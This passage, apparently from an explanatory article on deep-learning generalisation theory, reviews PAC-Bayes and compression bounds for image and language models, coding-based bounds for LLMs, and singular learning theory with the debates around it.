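$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=E_{h\sim Q}\Big[\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\Big],$$

plus a term of order $\ln N$. If $Q$ always picks the same function, this is $\ln(1/P(h))$ again. If $Q$ picks evenly among 1,000 functions with 100-bit codes, the divergence corresponds to only 90 bits, because it doesn't matter which of the 1,000 comes up.

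PAC-Bayes also works with real-valued weights, where any single setting has prior probability zero. If $Q$ is the prior restricted to a region of weight space with prior probability $p$, its divergence from the prior is $\ln(1/p)$. A large region of good weight settings therefore gives a small bound.

### Random labels and short codes

Unlike a bound on a whole class, a bound based on code length can differ between true and random labels. For given inputs, functions with codes of at most $N-10$ bits can produce at most $2^{N-10}$ labellings, so the probability that any of them fits $N$ random binary labels is at most about 0.1%. A network that fits $N$ random labels therefore almost certainly has a code of more than $N-10$ bits. For large $N$, its bound is at least about $\sqrt{\ln2/2}\approx0.59$, which correctly allows for a true error of 1/2. A network with the same architecture trained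 on true labels may have a much shorter code.

For the CIFAR-10 networks, trained on 50,000 images, the bound is vacuous unless the code is shorter than about 144,000 bits, or roughly a tenth of a bit per weight. Rounding the weights can't shorten the code that much on its own. According to *Bound to Disagree* (2026), Zhou and colleagues (2019) shortened the code by training fewer parameters or rounding them. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) then trained networks within a small subspace of the weights and rounded the result.

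The weighted bound has a two-sided version with $\ln(2/\delta)$ in place of $\ln(1/\delta)$, so Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem applies to it. No valid code can therefore make the bound small for the trained classifier in their linear example. The surrogate without the noise weights can have a short code. Compression bounds also replace the trained model with a surrogate, and they guarantee only the compressed model's performance.

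### Language models, one document at a time

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, uniform guessing has a loss of $\log_2V$, so a bound on the loss that exceeds this value is vacuous.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first bounds below this level. They mixed the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing, because the loss would otherwise have no upper limit, since a model can give the correct token a probability near zero. They treated each whole document as one sample, because tokens in the same text are not independent.

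$N$ is small when it counts documents, and language models often have hundreds of times more weights than training documents, so the compression had to be extreme. SubLoRA starts from random weights and trains only a small vector. A fixed random matrix and a low-rank formula expand this vector into changes to the large weight matrices. Only the vector needs a code, because a random seed reproduces everything else.

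For a 124-million-weight model with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the bound was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. Without this compression, the bound was 70.76. Larger models, with up to 849 million weights, had slightly better bounds. However, the compressed 124-million-weight model had a loss of 10.53 on new text, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary one, and often produced ungrammatical sentences.

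### Treating tokens as samples

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens instead of documents as data points, so $N$ becomes the number of tokens. For a model fixed in advance, the difference between a token's expected loss given the preceding text and its actual loss has mean zero, whatever that text is. The running total of these differences is therefore a martingale, the mathematical model of a fair game. Azuma's inequality gives martingales essentially the same bound that Hoeffding's gives sums of independent terms. The weighted union bound then extends this bound to every model with a code.

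The result bounds the expected loss when each next token is redrawn but the training contexts stay fixed, rather than the usual true error, so it gives no guarantee for new contexts. If every context allowed only one continuation, this expected loss would equal the training loss and the bound would be trivial. Real text usually allows many continuations, and the 2024 paper measured high uncertainty about the next token even late in a passage.

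The table lists the paper's results for models compressed only by rounding their weights after training. The models from Meta's LLaMA2 family are rounded to 2 bits per weight.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Bound, bits per token | Guessing | Bound on top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 9 billion | 7.61 | 15.62 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 9 billion | 10.47 | 15.62 | 89.5% |
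| LLaMA2-7B | 7 billion | 1.2 trillion | 4.28 | 14.97 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 13 billion | 1.2 trillion | 4.51 | 14.97 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 70 billion | 1.2 trillion | 6.39 | 14.97 | 58.3% |

Top-1 error is the share of tokens for which the model's most likely prediction is wrong. At 2 bits per weight, the square-root term in this bound is about 0.06 for the 7-billion-weight model and 0.20 for the 70-billion-weight one. That gap is larger than the difference between their bounds, so the larger model presumably fits the text better, but its longer code raises the bound by more than the better fit lowers it.

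These guarantees cover far more than word frequencies. The 2024 paper computed the same type of bound for Markov chains, which predict the next token from the last few, and the best result on the GPT-2 data was 10.5 bits.

### When there are more samples than weights

When tokens count as samples, $N$ is usually larger than $W$. The models in the table have between 12 and 171 tokens per weight. The bound then does not require a tiny effective $d$, because even a $d$ proportional to $W$ can be small compared with $N$.

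Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, which is roughly the best use of a fixed computing budget. They define the complexity

$$\mathcal C=\frac WN\,b\ln2$$

(leaving out a negligible term with $\delta$) and replace Azuma's inequality with one that takes account of how much the loss varies. With losses now in nats, which use natural logarithms, the gap is at most

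$$\mathcal C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal C}+\sqrt{2\mathcal C}+\text{(increase in training loss from rounding)},$$

where $\Sigma$ measures the variation in the loss. The earlier method gives a main term of order $\sqrt{\mathcal C}\ln V$, which is larger when $\mathcal C$ is small. In their worked example, with 3 bits per weight and 50,000 possible tokens, $\mathcal C$ is about 1/9 and the gap is at most about 1.8 nats. The training loss is around 2 and guessing scores about 11, so the guarantee is useful but not tight.

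They evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights, using 4-bit rounding. They left out the largest model because its weights couldn't be rounded properly. The bound improved with model size because $\Sigma$ and the rounding error fell. But $\mathcal C$ stayed at about 0.14 because $W/N$ and $b$ were fixed. The terms that depend only on $\mathcal C$ made up most of the bound.

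### Codes that follow training

Reducing $\mathcal C$ further requires a code whose length grows more slowly than $W$. Prequential coding does this by describing the training process instead of the weights. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the next batch of data using the current network's predictions, and both then train on that batch. They repeat this until training ends, at which point the receiver has both the data and the trained network.

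Most of this message describes the data. Finzi and colleagues subtract the cost of encoding the same data with the final network and treat the remainder as the information in the model. For the Pythia models, the remainder grows roughly like $\sqrt W$ and would fall below the 4-bit file size at 20 to 30 billion weights. It is only an estimate, because it isn't the length of an actual code for the network.

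Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, give the remainder a firmer basis. They prove that when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the expected remainder is an upper bound on a description length for the weights, under the distribution of weights that the training algorithm produces. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it correlated above 0.9 with the generalisation gap. This correlation is encouraging, but the resulting bound could still be vacuous.

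*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) constructs an actual code for a network. A student model generates possible training batches from its own predictions, using a random seed known to the receiver. A teacher model, trained on real data, selects one so that the selected batches follow the teacher's distribution. The message contains only the index of the selected batch, which takes about $\mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student})$ bits, now with logarithms to base 2. The receiver generates the same batch from the seed and index and trains an identical student on it, without the teacher.

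The length of this code depends on how much the teacher and student disagree, not directly on $W$. For models trained on 20 tokens per weight, it was near 1 bit per weight, and this figure fell as models grew. The resulting bounds are tighter than those from 4-bit rounding, even assuming that rounding does no harm. Going from 4 bits per weight to 1 would reduce $\mathcal C$ from 0.14 to 0.035, and the two terms that depend only on $\mathcal C$ and $V$ from about 2.0 nats to 0.64.

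At that sample size, 1 bit per weight corresponds to $d$ of about $W/9$ in $(eN/d)^d$. This is the smallest effective $d$ that these bounds support for large language models, and it isn't orders of magnitude below $W$. It applies to the student, which imitates the original model. Qiu and colleagues calculate the code length without writing out the message, because choosing batches efficiently enough would take time exponential in the divergence.

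The same code predicts overfitting. During repeated training on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling, but the code length grew fast enough that the bound was tightest after about one pass through the data.

### Coding only part of a model

If someone chose a base model without using the sample, only later changes to it need to be encoded. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies such bounds to adaptors, small additions that specialise a model for judging text. Shorter descriptions gave tighter guarantees, but a bound from held-out data was similar for adaptors that performed about equally well, even when their description lengths differed by a factor of 1,000.

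*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the logarithm of the number of functions by $s\ln(em/s)$, much like the Sauer–Shelah bound. Here $s$ is the number of concepts a simplified model may use, and $m$ is the size of the pool they come from. With $s=1{,}000$ and $m=100{,}000$, this is about 5,600, however many weights the model has. But the count covers only the choice of concepts, so the rest of the model must not depend on the $N$ samples. The generalisation bound also adds the loss caused by the simplification, and it assumes the pool leaves out little that matters.

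### The volume of near-optimal weights

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, replaces the $W/2$ in the Bayesian information criterion with a smaller number that measures volume. Let $K(w)$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution of the data to the one that weights $w$ predict. It is zero for weights that describe the truth exactly. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the prior volume of the weights with $K(w)\leq\varepsilon$ as approximately

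$$c\,\varepsilon^\lambda\Big(\ln\frac1\varepsilon\Big)^{m-1}$$

for small $\varepsilon$, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient and $m$ here is a whole number called the multiplicity. If there is a single best setting and $K$ rises quadratically in every direction, the region is an ellipsoid whose radius is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Its volume is then proportional to $\varepsilon^{W/2}$, so $\lambda=W/2$. In general $\lambda\leq W/2$.

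For a two-weight example, let the output be $f(x)=abx$ plus noise of variance 1, with $a$ and $b$ between −1 and 1, and let the true function be zero. If the mean of $x^2$ is 2, then $K=a^2b^2$. This is zero whenever $a=0$ or $b=0$, so the best weights form two crossing lines. To find the area where $a^2b^2\leq\varepsilon$, write $r=\sqrt\varepsilon$ and look at positive $a$ and $b$. For $a\leq r$ every $b$ qualifies, and for larger $a$ the limit is $b\leq r/a$. The total area over all four quadrants is

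$$4\Big(r+\int_r^1\frac ra\,da\Big)=4\sqrt\varepsilon\Big(1+\tfrac12\ln\frac1\varepsilon\Big).$$

So $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$, while $W/2=1$. At $\varepsilon=0.0001$ the area is 0.22. For an ordinary bowl, $K=a^2+b^2$, it would be 0.0003.

This matters for a Bayesian learner, which averages over all weight settings according to how well they fit. With $N$ samples it can't distinguish settings whose $K$ is below about $1/N$. These have a prior volume of about $N^{-\lambda}$, and minus the logarithm of that is $\lambda\ln N$. Watanabe's theorem makes this precise. It says that minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the data, averaged over the prior, exceeds the true distribution's own score by

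$$\lambda\ln N-(m-1)\ln\ln N,$$

up to a term that stays bounded in probability as $N$ grows. For $f=abx$ and a million samples, this comes to 4.3, compared with 13.8 for $(W/2)\ln N$. The expected prediction error of a Bayesian learner, measured by the divergence, is about $\lambda/N$.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect $\lambda$ to code length. They give each candidate distribution a code whose length is minus the logarithm of the share of weight space that nearly reproduces it. They prove that describing the data this way adds $\lambda\ln N-(m-1)\ln\ln N$ to the code length, to leading order. The proof assumes independent samples and a true distribution that the model can represent exactly.

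Urdshals and colleagues also tested the idea on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Models with larger estimates of $\lambda$ needed finer rounding to preserve their performance, and the relation was nearly linear over much of training. But the true $\lambda$ of a large transformer is unknown, and they warn that the estimates are sensitive to the estimation method's settings.

### Why λ does not bound the growth function

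The learning coefficient depends on both the model and the true distribution. For example, the model $f(x)=a^2x$ has one weight, $a$. If the true slope is 0, then $K$ is proportional to $a^4$ and $\lambda=1/4$. If the true slope is 1/4, then $K$ rises quadratically around $a=1/2$ and $a=-1/2$, and $\lambda=1/2$. The class of functions, and therefore its growth function, is the same in both cases.

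A model can also have a small $\lambda$ and a large VC dimension. Suppose the output is $\sin(\omega x)$ plus noise, with $|\omega|\leq R$, inputs uniform on $[0,1]$ and a true frequency of 1. Then $\lambda=1/2$ for every $R>1$, but the VC dimension of the corresponding sine classifiers grows without limit as $R$ increases. $R$ affects only the constant $c$, which is not part of the leading term.

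Watanabe's result describes Bayesian averaging in the limit of large $N$, so it can't replace the parameter count in a bound that must hold for every distribution at a given $N$. Levine calls it a central open question whether the same geometry predicts what gradient descent finds.

PAC-Bayes gives a version that is proved for any finite sample size $N$. If weights that fit the training data well have prior probability $p$, the bound for a predictor that draws from them at random contains $\ln(1/p)$. However, $p$ is hard to estimate for an actual network.

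### Do redundant weights cause a problem for VC theory?

Supporters of singular learning theory often point out that many weight settings give the same function, so the number of weights is a poor measure of complexity. Vinayak Pathak objected that this is not a criticism of VC theory. The VC dimension depends only on the labellings a class can produce, so redundant weights never raise it.

Pathak is right about this. The two-weight classifier that answers 1 where $abx>0$ computes the same functions as the one-weight classifier that uses $cx$. It produces at most three labellings of any sample and has a VC dimension of 1. The criticism does apply to the Bayesian information criterion, which uses $W/2$ directly.

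Pathak also saw a weakness in measures that depend on the true distribution, which the learner doesn't know. If a theory may use samples to learn about that distribution, one could simply measure the error on a test set.

Jesse Hoogland replied that dependence on the distribution is a strength. VC theory bounds the worst case over the whole class, and that bound is useless for networks that can fit random labels. Hoogland largely accepted the point about test sets for new data from the same distribution, but wanted a theory that also explains what happens when the distribution changes, while acknowledging that existing results in singular learning theory also concern data from the same distribution. Pathak agreed that VC theory explains neural networks poorly and had not meant to claim otherwise. So their remaining disagreement was mostly about what a theory of generalisation should do.

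### Does a large volume mean a simple function?

Hoogland also explains generalisation by claiming that simple functions occupy more volume, so training finds them more easily. Joar Skalse argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory doesn't establish this. A function's volume depends on how the weights determine the function, and Watanabe's theorem doesn't require simple functions to have more of it.

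Skalse's example is a model of degree-4 polynomials with 15 weights, in which $x^4$ is supposed to have a lower $\lambda$ than simpler functions that fit the same point. A commenter wasn't sure that it does. The comment implies that the five coefficients are products of one, two, three, four and five separate weights. If so, each coefficient contributes 1/2, so $\lambda$ is 5/2 for every polynomial in the class.

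The general claim is still correct, as an example with one weight $b$ shows. Let $f(x)=(1+b^3)x^4$. The function $x^4$ corresponds to $b=0$, where $K$ is proportional to $b^6$ and $\lambda=1/6$. The zero function corresponds to $b=-1$, where $\lambda=1/2$. The more complicated function has the larger volume only because of how the formula depends on $b$.

In the discussion that followed, Daniel Murfet separated two questions. The first is how a model with too many weights can generalise at all, which Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on real data, which the theory is far from answering. Skalse agreed with this description of the criticism and credits Murfet with clarifying the point.

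Skalse's own explanation is that the probability of getting a function from random network weights falls exponentially with the function's complexity, and that gradient descent behaves roughly like drawing at random from the weights that fit the data. If both claims hold, simple functions have large volumes and the PAC-Bayes bound for them is small. But both claims are empirical, and Skalse describes them as approximations.

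### Preferences instead of restrictions

Wilson concludes more broadly from the weighted union bound that the class can be very large as long as the learner prefers functions with high prior weight. This differs from the usual advice to restrict the class to avoid overfitting. Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias and argues that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization".

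One of Wilson's experiments used a 15th-degree polynomial with a penalty that was heavier on higher powers of $x$. Across three regression problems and a range of sample sizes, it did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial. It used the higher powers only when they were needed to fit the data. Because enough data can override the penalty, the right degree doesn't have to be known in advance, as it would with a hard limit.

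Wilson is right that the mathematics is old and that it gives non-vacuous guarantees for networks with billions of weights, but it is less clear whether it explains their success. The bound shows that a network with low training error and a short code will do well on new data from the same distribution, but it doesn't show why training finds such a network. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their training curves provide evidence that the models contain relatively little information, but don't explain why.
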